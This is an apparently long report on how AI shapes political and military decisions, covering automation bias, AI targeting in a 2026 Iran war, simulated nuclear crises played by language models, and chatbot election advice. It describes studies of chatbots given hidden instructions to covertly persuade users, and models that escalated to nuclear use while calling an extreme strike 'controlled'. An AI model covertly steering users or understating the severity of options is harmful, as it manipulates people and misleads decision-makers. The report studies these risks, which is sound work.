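The conversations suggest why noticing the chatbot's slant might not help. All three versions used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but emphasised different considerations. The conservative version talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. A participant who notices the conservative version's slant has still been thinking about veterans, who do need services. To correct for the slant, she would have to work out how much she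 would have cared about them if the chatbot hadn't mentioned them.

The researchers biased these chatbots on purpose, which matters because a model's default lean may not have the same effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans discuss policy proposals with chatbots for three minutes at a time. Some chatbots had instructions to argue for one side, while others had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The chatbots told to argue moved people's answers by 10.6 percentage points more than the others, which had no detectable effect even though the researchers had picked models that leaned one way on the topic. The estimate for those other chatbots was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter.

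So the budget experiment shows how someone who controls a chatbot's hidden instructions could influence a mayor, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. However, Aldahoul and colleagues recorded only whether people supported or opposed a proposal. A budget might reveal smaller shifts, because someone can move 2% of it without switching from support to opposition. Fisher and colleagues measured budgets only straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether participants would have made the same choices a week later.

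### What makes people more or less likely to follow advice

Expertise in the task seems to give the best protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four without, specialists did tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also used specialists on realistic tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker than in the other six. Many of those six paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, to judge things they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The specialists may have done better because they knew more or because they cared more. The aircraft experiment suggests that skill, or confidence in it, matters too. People who got every practice round right switched their answers after 18% of AI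 recommendations, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

This is only partly reassuring for governments. A hydrologist who reads an AI summary about river levels is an expert working in her own field, but her minister may have come from the transport ministry last month. On most decisions, the minister is more like the online workers than the specialists in these studies, except that she cares about the result.

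Knowing about AI probably helps less than knowing about the task. In the budget experiment, people who said they knew more about AI than most were sometimes less influenced, but in a separate test of opinions the effect was clear only for Democrats on one kind of topic. Aldahoul and colleagues found that familiarity with language models made no difference to how far people moved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which attitudes toward AI did make a difference. Among 2,784 people who checked an AI's suggested labels, those with more favourable attitudes toward AI were less likely to correct its mistakes, and so were people for whom a correction took extra effort.

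That effect of effort is the closest these studies come to testing time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds also gave them less time, hid more of the aircraft, and always came last. Any of these could explain the difference. A proper test would show the same pictures in random order and vary only the time limit. That test would be worth running because officials are often short of time, and the overworked financial analysts in Xue and colleagues' study suffered most from having more material to weigh.

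Prior beliefs also affect whether people follow advice, though not consistently. People in the Dutch experiment followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype, and Aldahoul and colleagues' participants moved less when a chatbot argued against their own party. In the budget experiment, however, people whose chatbot disagreed with their party changed the most on average. This may be partly because a Democrat who already gives education plenty of money has less room to move in the liberal direction. The budget result also means that a briefing could move a minister against her own inclinations, unlike the flattery studied in earlier experiments.

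Reliance is harder to measure when the advice is a written argument rather than a number. If an AI estimates the cost of a sea wall, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far an official moves her own estimate toward the AI's. They can't do that with a three-page argument for building the wall. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) instead measures how similar people's written plans for an event are to the AI's advice. That is a reasonable start, but an official can copy the AI's phrases while rejecting its conclusion, or accept the conclusion and rewrite every sentence. The second of the paper's two experiments randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. An official who feels surer of her own view after reading the AI's argument has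 less reason to look for a second opinion, whether or not the argument was good.

Fluent arguments also come with reasons. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely on AI more than they should, although people usually assume that reasons make bad advice easier to catch. Explanations reduce this overreliance only when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a chatbot says "the wall is cheaper because the council already owns the land," an official can look up the owner in a minute. She may also be persuaded by "the wall offers better long-term value," which gives her nothing to look up. No study described here compared the same advice given as a bare number and as an argument, so we can't say how much of a chatbot's influence comes from its prose.

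### From the laboratory to the cabinet room

Researchers have run few of these experiments on serving officials and hardly any, it seems, on elected politicians. Apart from the studies of Dutch civil servants and the 538 managers, most of the work on officials examines their performance with AI or their attitudes to it, not how far their estimates move when a model contradicts them. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, ran a field experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland on how generative AI affects performance in complex work. An experiment in *AI adoption in public administration* found that public sector managers and staff were mostly sceptical of using AI for internal management. Interviews and case studies published by the European Commission describe civil servants who value generative AI as an assistant, and also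 report concerns about over-reliance.

Rønning (2026) has registered a better test, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, in which people who say they have formal leadership responsibility will work through three cases. One group will get AI advice after its first answer to each case, and the other will get it only in the third. Comparing the groups on the third case should show whether earlier exposure to AI advice makes leaders rely on it more. The advice will be written beforehand, so the leaders won't be able to question it as they could a chatbot.

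Ministers rarely receive AI advice directly, so even a good experiment with leaders would leave out the important effect of the staff who pass it on. Suppose an analyst, a senior adviser and the minister each think flood defences need £600 million, and a model tells the analyst £700 million. If each of them moves halfway toward the figure they receive, the analyst reports £650 million, the adviser reports £625 million and the minister settles on £612.5 million. Most of the model's influence is gone because all three had their own estimates. If the adviser and the minister have no estimates of their own, the analyst's £650 million reaches the budget unchanged. If the analyst has none either, the model's £700 million reaches the budget unchanged.

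Real offices probably fall somewhere between these cases, and much depends on whether people further up the chain form their own view or only check that the memo makes sense. More reviewers don't necessarily make a decision safer. If three people each had an independent 50% chance of catching a serious mistake, it would get past all of them 12.5% of the time. If the second and third assume that somebody has already checked, and their chances fall to 20% and 10%, it gets past them all 36% of the time. This calculation also covers only mistakes that appear on the page, not what an AI leaves out. The West Point experiment and most of the others couldn't test whether people notice such omissions.

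The minister may also not know that a model was involved. By the time the £650 million figure reaches her, it is the department's estimate, so any distrust she has of algorithms won't affect how she treats it. The Dutch results suggest that this might not change how closely she follows the advice, since people there treated human and algorithmic predictions much alike. But a reader who knows that a model wrote a passage can check for mistakes that models tend to make, such as invented article numbers. She has no reason to do that when the passage looks like an official's work.

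Higher stakes could make people more careful. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people grow warier of algorithms as decisions become more serious, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to depend partly on accountability. A minister who expects questions in parliament has a stronger reason to check a figure than someone earning a few dollars online, and she has staff to check it for her. But she lacks prompt feedback. People in the aircraft experiment learned within seconds whether their practice answers were right, while a minister may wait years to find out whether a flood scheme was a good choice and will probably have changed jobs by then.

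Better AI won't necessarily keep officials alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better model can still lead to fewer bad decisions, even if officials check it less carefully. Suppose one model is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and an official catches half of its mistakes, which leaves ten bad decisions. If a better model is wrong in only two cases, and she catches just one mistake in ten because she checks less carefully, about two bad decisions remain. But those two may do more damage than the other ten if they occur in unusual situations, such as a kind of flood that the country has never had.

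Officials can also follow advice they don't believe. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports research from the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and the business school ESMT Berlin, which found that managers penalise staff for ignoring AI recommendations even when the staff know better. An analyst might think a model's ranking of flood schemes is probably wrong but follow it anyway, because if a town then floods she can point to the system, whereas if she had overridden it her manager would ask why. A researcher who saw only her final answer would record automation bias, but teaching her the limits of AI wouldn't help, because she already knows them.

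## AI in decisions about war and crisis

Political leaders decide whether to use military force, and usually leave the choice of individual targets to commanders and their staff. In international law, the United Nations Charter restricts when a state may use force, and humanitarian law governs how it fights. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that scholars and governments have focused on AI on the battlefield and neglected AI in "the war-room", where leaders discuss whether to start a war.

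A leader deciding whether to go to war needs to know how serious a threat is, how the adversary would respond to an attack, and what would happen if she did nothing. AI can estimate all three. According to Erskine and Miller, the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks. AI could also start a war more directly, for example if automated defences responded to a cyberattack before any leader had considered the consequences. Erskine and Miller think that AI will inevitably contribute more directly to decisions about going to war, but they admit that this is still speculation.

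There is much more evidence about targeting. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the 2026 war to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can also help staff rank the ways to hit a target, taking account of fuel and munitions. It cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

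Some targeting decisions are also political. The targets on the first day of the Iran war included the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Attacking a head of state is a political decision, even though Maven can rank him alongside targets such as radar stations.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

On 28 February 2026, Donald Trump ordered a joint US-Israeli attack on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

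By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. In November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said the targeting systems are meant to find as many valuable targets as possible and don't assess whether hitting them will win the war.

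If Feldstein is right, AI that only picks targets can still affect the decision to go to war. A president who hears that his forces can hit 1,000 targets in a day may expect a quick victory and be more willing to attack. But there is no public evidence that this expectation influenced Trump, and the reporting on AI in this war is mostly about how the military chose its targets.

### The school in Minab

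A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts range from about 150 to about 180 deaths.

The main accounts of the cause agree that the military used outdated information. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard base, in a building that used to be part of it. Officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report quoted by FlowingData (2026). The accounts differ on how much AI contributed.

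Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human error. The base had probably been on a target list that the United States compiled over decades. Analysts missed the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it's unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti thinks AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake. But his account of the final review is based on usual practice, not on records of what happened at Minab.

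A Los Angeles Times report, summarised by The Decoder, also describes human and organisational failures. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems didn't share information with one another.

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. The review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on the AI system Maven had all contributed to the Minab strike, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The headline overstates the findings, which treat reliance on AI as one cause among several. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab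 Strike* (2026).

All of these accounts could be true. Maven may have recommended the site because the database listed it as part of a base, and reviewers who consulted the same database would have found nothing wrong. To determine how much AI mattered, investigators would need to know whether the reviewers would have caught the mistake with more time, or if a person had recommended the site.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. That may be correct even if Maven did recommend the school, because software can work as designed and still pass on a wrong entry from a database. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. That is likely, but we would still not know how closely that person checked the target.

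Claude's part is even less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets, which fits Albergotti's description of Claude as a tool for summarising documents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. He also said that the use of AI in the strike had not crossed the company's "red lines", according to an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT on Iran Herald. Since he didn't know Claude's role, he could be sure of this only if the red lines permit every role short of making the final decision.

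Claude was not the only language model involved in the war. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said in a lawsuit that it had used Grok, Elon Musk's AI, for strikes on Iran. By October the Pentagon, which had been in a public dispute with Anthropic, had replaced the company's AI, according to a Palantir executive quoted in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026).

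The Pentagon's inquiry could answer many of these questions. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", and in July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November. Meanwhile, a UN mission has found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

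### How long anyone looked at each target

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds. That would be the time available to check each target only if a single team checked them all, one after another, on the day of the strikes. If 50 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have 20 targets and could spend 72 minutes on each.

Much of the checking also happened before the war. A base that had been on the list for ten years might have had many hours of review, or none since the year somebody added it. Suppose reviewers spent an hour on each of 900 fixed targets before the war and two minutes on each of 100 moving ones during it. The average would be about 54 minutes, which is no guide to how long they spent on the moving targets.

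More time helps only if reviewers have something new to look at. A reviewer who spent an hour rereading the old file on the Minab base would have had little reason to doubt it, while a five-minute internet search might have turned up the school's own website.

The average time between strikes probably becomes more informative as a war goes on, because staff use up the prepared list and have to find and check new targets during the fighting. After the first day, the United States and Israel struck about 12,000 more targets in roughly four weeks, or about one every three and a half minutes. Feldstein says that operators' time to review a target is "exceedingly small", and that this makes meaningful human control harder. No published figures show how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, or for how long.

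Speed can also increase the number of mistakes, even if AI makes each strike more accurate. Suppose human planners can prepare 200 strikes a day and misidentify two targets in every 1,000, while planners with AI prepare 1,000 a day and misidentify one in every 1,000. The AI halves the error rate, but wrong strikes rise from two to five every five days. Whether more civilians die over the whole war depends on whether the military strikes more targets in total or just gets through the same list sooner.

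Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that this harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies how the military already works could produce the same mistakes faster. He thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results, because a military that doesn't study its strikes can't tell whether its tools are helping.

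Faster analysis may help a leader who is deciding whether to use force. Suppose a president has 30 minutes to respond to a warning of a missile attack, and her staff need 15 of them to assess it. If AI cuts the assessment to five minutes, she has 25 minutes to think instead of 15. But if the adversary also speeds up, leaving her only 15 minutes to respond, she has ten minutes to think. That is hardly enough time for advisers to change their minds as many of President Kennedy's did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They held 43 hours of recorded meetings, and many of them moved from favouring an air strike to favouring a naval blockade.

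### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers can't test AI in a real nuclear crisis, so they have language models play simulated ones. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne ran a more elaborate simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

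Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of these actions without numbers. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

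Each model played a side 14 times, counting its game against itself twice. The table shows the share of those 14 in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident had escalated an already extreme choice. In all 21 games, no model used any of the eight options that involved conceding anything, from a minimal concession to surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which includes threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

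Deadlines seemed to make a great difference to GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six times it played a side without a deadline and in all eight times it played with a deadline. If deadlines had no effect, a split this uneven would come up by chance about three times in 1,000. However, that calculation treats the results as independent, and two of the six came from the same game. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Still, the result suggests that a government that tested a model only in unhurried scenarios could misjudge what the model would recommend in a crisis.

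These rates don't necessarily predict what AI would advise a president to do. Payne asked the models to play leaders, some of whom he described as tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios he told them that an opportunity might not come again. Every game had a winner. A model that writes a plausible next move for such a character may give different advice when an official asks about the risks of a real strike. The official could also consult generals and diplomats, and could reject the model's advice. No humans played the games, so the results can't show whether people given the same roles and rules would have used fewer nuclear weapons.

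When GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, it described the choice as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". A president who read only that description in an AI's advice might not realise how extreme the option was.

### Models and human experts

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and did not respond in any meaningful way to differences between opponents. Those models are now more than two years old. Payne's games suggest that newer models may respond better to such differences, since they formed distinct and often accurate pictures of one another.

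Even a good comparison of models with experts doesn't show what experts do when a model advises them. Deadlines could be especially dangerous, because a hurried official may check the model's advice less just when it becomes more aggressive. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than comparable civilians, but they could check the advice against a picture. A president has no similar way to check whether an adversary is bluffing.

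### Developers' choices in decisions to use force

Erskine and Miller argue that technology companies are gaining a role in decisions about war. Governments increasingly depend on privately built systems to understand threats, and the choices companies make in building them affect what leaders see. They cite Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model that Scale AI adapted and promoted for planning military operations and understanding adversaries' vulnerabilities. To adapt the model, someone had to choose what material to use and decide what counts as a good answer about an adversary.

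A technical choice in a warning system can have political consequences. Suppose an adversary is preparing an attack on one day in 1,000. If a developer sets the software so that it raises an alarm on 90% of those days and a false alarm on 1% of the others, about 8% of the alarms will be real. If the developer makes it more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of preparations but gives false alarms on 5% of other days, only about 2% will be real. The message "the system has detected preparations for an attack" is therefore about four times as likely to be true under the first setting, and the president who reads it may not know that a developer chose the setting.

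The governments and militaries that buy these systems make some of these choices too. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. A defence ministry could also set the alarm threshold itself, and intelligence agencies had to decide when to raise an alarm long before they had AI. Erskine and Miller don't trace any actual decision to go to war to a developer's choice. Their argument is strongest where the government can't inspect or change the setting, or doesn't know it exists.

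Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022. Erskine and Miller see very little interest anywhere in letting AI make the decision. But these pledges don't protect a president from bad advice, because if she launches missiles in response to a false alarm she believes, she has still made the decision herself. Erskine and Miller worry that she will defer to an AI system because its fluent answers look like the product of careful judgement.

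### Whether AI reduces misperception

Leaders already misjudge their adversaries without AI, and some commentators think AI could make nuclear crises more stable. It can read more than any staff, and it doesn't get frightened. The evidence that AI could help is strongest for errors of fact. A web search could have revealed the school in Minab, and the combat system on the USS Vincennes had correct data about the airliner that its crew shot down.

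An adversary's intentions are harder to judge, because the adversary may be hiding them or may not have decided what to do. In Payne's games without deadlines, the models were fairly good at predicting one another. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Their forecasts were worse when the stakes were highest. In one game with a deadline, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted another threat. GPT-5.2 instead chose an extreme nuclear action, which an accident turned into all-out war. The models were also predicting other language models, which may be easier for them than predicting a foreign president.

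Accurate predictions of an adversary's behavior can also lead to escalation. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's opponents correctly predicted that it would hold back, and they escalated for that reason. A president who learns from an accurate AI forecast that her adversary won't fight back may be more willing to attack.

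## What chatbots tell voters, and what governments hear from citizens

A president who goes to war has to answer to voters afterward, and some of those voters will ask a chatbot to help them evaluate the decision. Citizens also use AI to write to their governments, and governments use it to read the messages they receive. AI can therefore affect both what voters know when they judge a decision and what leaders believe voters want.

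### How many voters ask chatbots about politics

Surveys from 2026 suggest that a minority of voters use chatbots for politics and that few let one help them choose a candidate. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news. In May, 15% of registered voters planned to ask a chatbot for political information, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for.

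*From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the week before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026. Of all respondents, 71% had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election, while 7% had used one to help decide how to vote. Among 16- to 24-year-olds, 13% had used one this way. This age group was also more likely to think AI's political information was biased (48%, compared with 40% of all respondents). Perhaps they know the faults of chatbots better, but use them anyway for their speed.

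Political use looks much rarer in records of real conversations. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) analysed data that Anthropic released on conversations in April and May. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, roughly the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations, or about 15 in every 100,000 of all American conversations, ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held primary elections in May.

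These records are compatible with the surveys. If every voter had 200 chatbot conversations a year and one of them was about politics, politics would make up only 0.5% of conversations, but every voter would have discussed politics with a chatbot. That one conversation might also take place the night before an election.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter named Taylor who wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election. Claude linked to voter guides, then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced. Tactical advice like this depends on a guess about how other people will vote. If a chatbot gave the same advice to enough voters, it could change the result it had predicted.

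### Whether the answers are accurate

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries with common questions about voting, such as how to register and who is running. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors. In early 2026, none of 402 answers did. Google's result is less impressive because, partway through the study, it began responding to many election questions with only a list of links, which gives no answer that could be wrong.

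Many of the accurate answers were incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time. Arizona, which had at least nine candidates, accounted for many of these omissions. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website, where a voter could have found the full list, in only 39.4% of its answers.

The think tank Demos got a much worse result when it tested five AI services on a single day before the Scottish election. Local Government Lawyer (2026) reports that about a third of the answers contained factual errors. The services gave the wrong election date, made up a candidate, and invented an expenses scandal. Reliability varied a lot between services, and one of the five was Replika, which people mostly use for companionship. The average may therefore exaggerate the risk to someone who asks one of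 the better chatbots.

Voters also make mistakes when they look things up without AI. The UK AI Security Institute found that people who researched political issues with chatbots gained about as much knowledge as people who used search engines. This is good evidence that chatbots don't generally leave voters less informed, but weaker evidence about rare but serious errors such as the invented scandal. Few people seem confident of catching those errors. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether information from AI was accurate.

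### Five models and the Japanese Communist Party

A chatbot can get its facts right and still give strange advice about whom to vote for. Japan held a snap election on 8 February 2026, after a campaign so short that parties released their manifestos only days before the vote. Eleven parties competed in the part of the election where voters choose a party instead of a candidate. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party to support.

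The researchers invented 1,100 voter profiles by combining two genders, urban or rural homes, 11 regions and 25 political conditions. In one condition, the voter gave no opinion. In the other 24, the voter took a left-leaning or right-leaning position on one of 12 issues and called that issue the most important. They sent every profile to four of the models on each of the last seven days of the campaign, and to the fifth model on five days, for a total of 36,300 requests. Each prompt told the model to search the web and name one party.

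The voter's opinions strongly affected which party the models recommended, while gender and location had little effect. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. When the voter supported the amendment, the chance that a model recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party rose by 50 to 68 points. Two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on the constitution and nuclear power, yet all five models favoured the Communists. Four newer models showed the same pattern in March.

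A general left-wing bias doesn't explain this. When the voter gave no opinion, three of the models recommended the Liberal Democrats at high rates, and four of the five named the Communists less than 2% of the time.

Miyazaki and Hall think the cause is what the models could read. The Communist Party runs an open website that includes its newspaper, Akahata, while major Japanese newspapers try to block AI companies' software. Akahata's articles look like ordinary newspaper articles, and models often classified it as news media instead of party publicity. In 42.2% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, party websites were the most common type of source, and most of the links to party sites went to the Communists.

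This explanation is plausible, but some of the study's results don't fit it well. xAI's Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet it favoured the Communists most strongly. When the researchers let Grok search the social network X as well, its recommendations for the Communists fell by only one percentage point. A model may also choose the party first and then cite the party's website in support. Researchers could test the explanation directly by blocking the Communist website, leaving every other source available, and checking whether the recommendations changed.

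The prompt may have contributed too, because it gave one opinion and allowed only one party as the answer. Suppose a model rates the Communists as a slightly better match than Reiwa for people who oppose the amendment. If it always names the best match, it will recommend the Communists to all of those people, although Reiwa would suit them nearly as well. Each answer would be defensible, but together they would give one party a large advantage. A chatbot could avoid this by listing every party that shares the voter's position.

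Better sources would also help, whatever caused the pattern. APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) proposes that election commissions publish comparable, machine-readable data on party positions.

This experiment included no real voters, so it can't show whether anyone would have followed the advice. According to the title of a 2025 study that Miyazaki and Hall cite, voting-advice chatbots "inform but seldom sway" young voters without a party.

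### How far chatbots move opinions

Chatbots can change people's opinions considerably by arguing for a position. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The AI raised agreement about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. Ordinary online workers raised it 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

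The debaters then spent another eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, and reached 9.7 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

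In another experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this influence had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Effects on donations were no longer detectable for either the AI or the human persuaders.

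A chatbot's immediate effect is large compared with that of campaign advertising. In Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted no more than a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns. Some of the difference may be due to the extra time, though it is hard to hold people's attention that long with an advertisement.

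### Eight weeks of covert argument

The people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which the chatbot could argue at length. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people while they used it for other things. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

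For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest had an ordinary version. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary version had one open conversation in which a chatbot challenged their view on basic income.

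The researchers asked about a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, well within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it 21 points. On a more sensitive measure combining three questions, the covert argument had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

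One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people with the covert version never saw it mentioned.

Rarity explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of receiving the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who received the argument because of the hidden instructions. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also short. They totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

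The difference between 1 and 21 points also comes partly from timing. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert mention might have come weeks before the final survey. If the 21 points faded as much as the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about three would remain after several months. The two studies covered different subjects and countries, so this is only a rough guide.

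Participants who used the covertly persuasive chatbot were also somewhat more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably lose more users. However, the researchers changed only the hidden instructions, and a company that also retrained its model might persuade people more effectively.

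### Warnings of bias

People are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot favours the opposing party. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among participants who received no warning of bias, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less.

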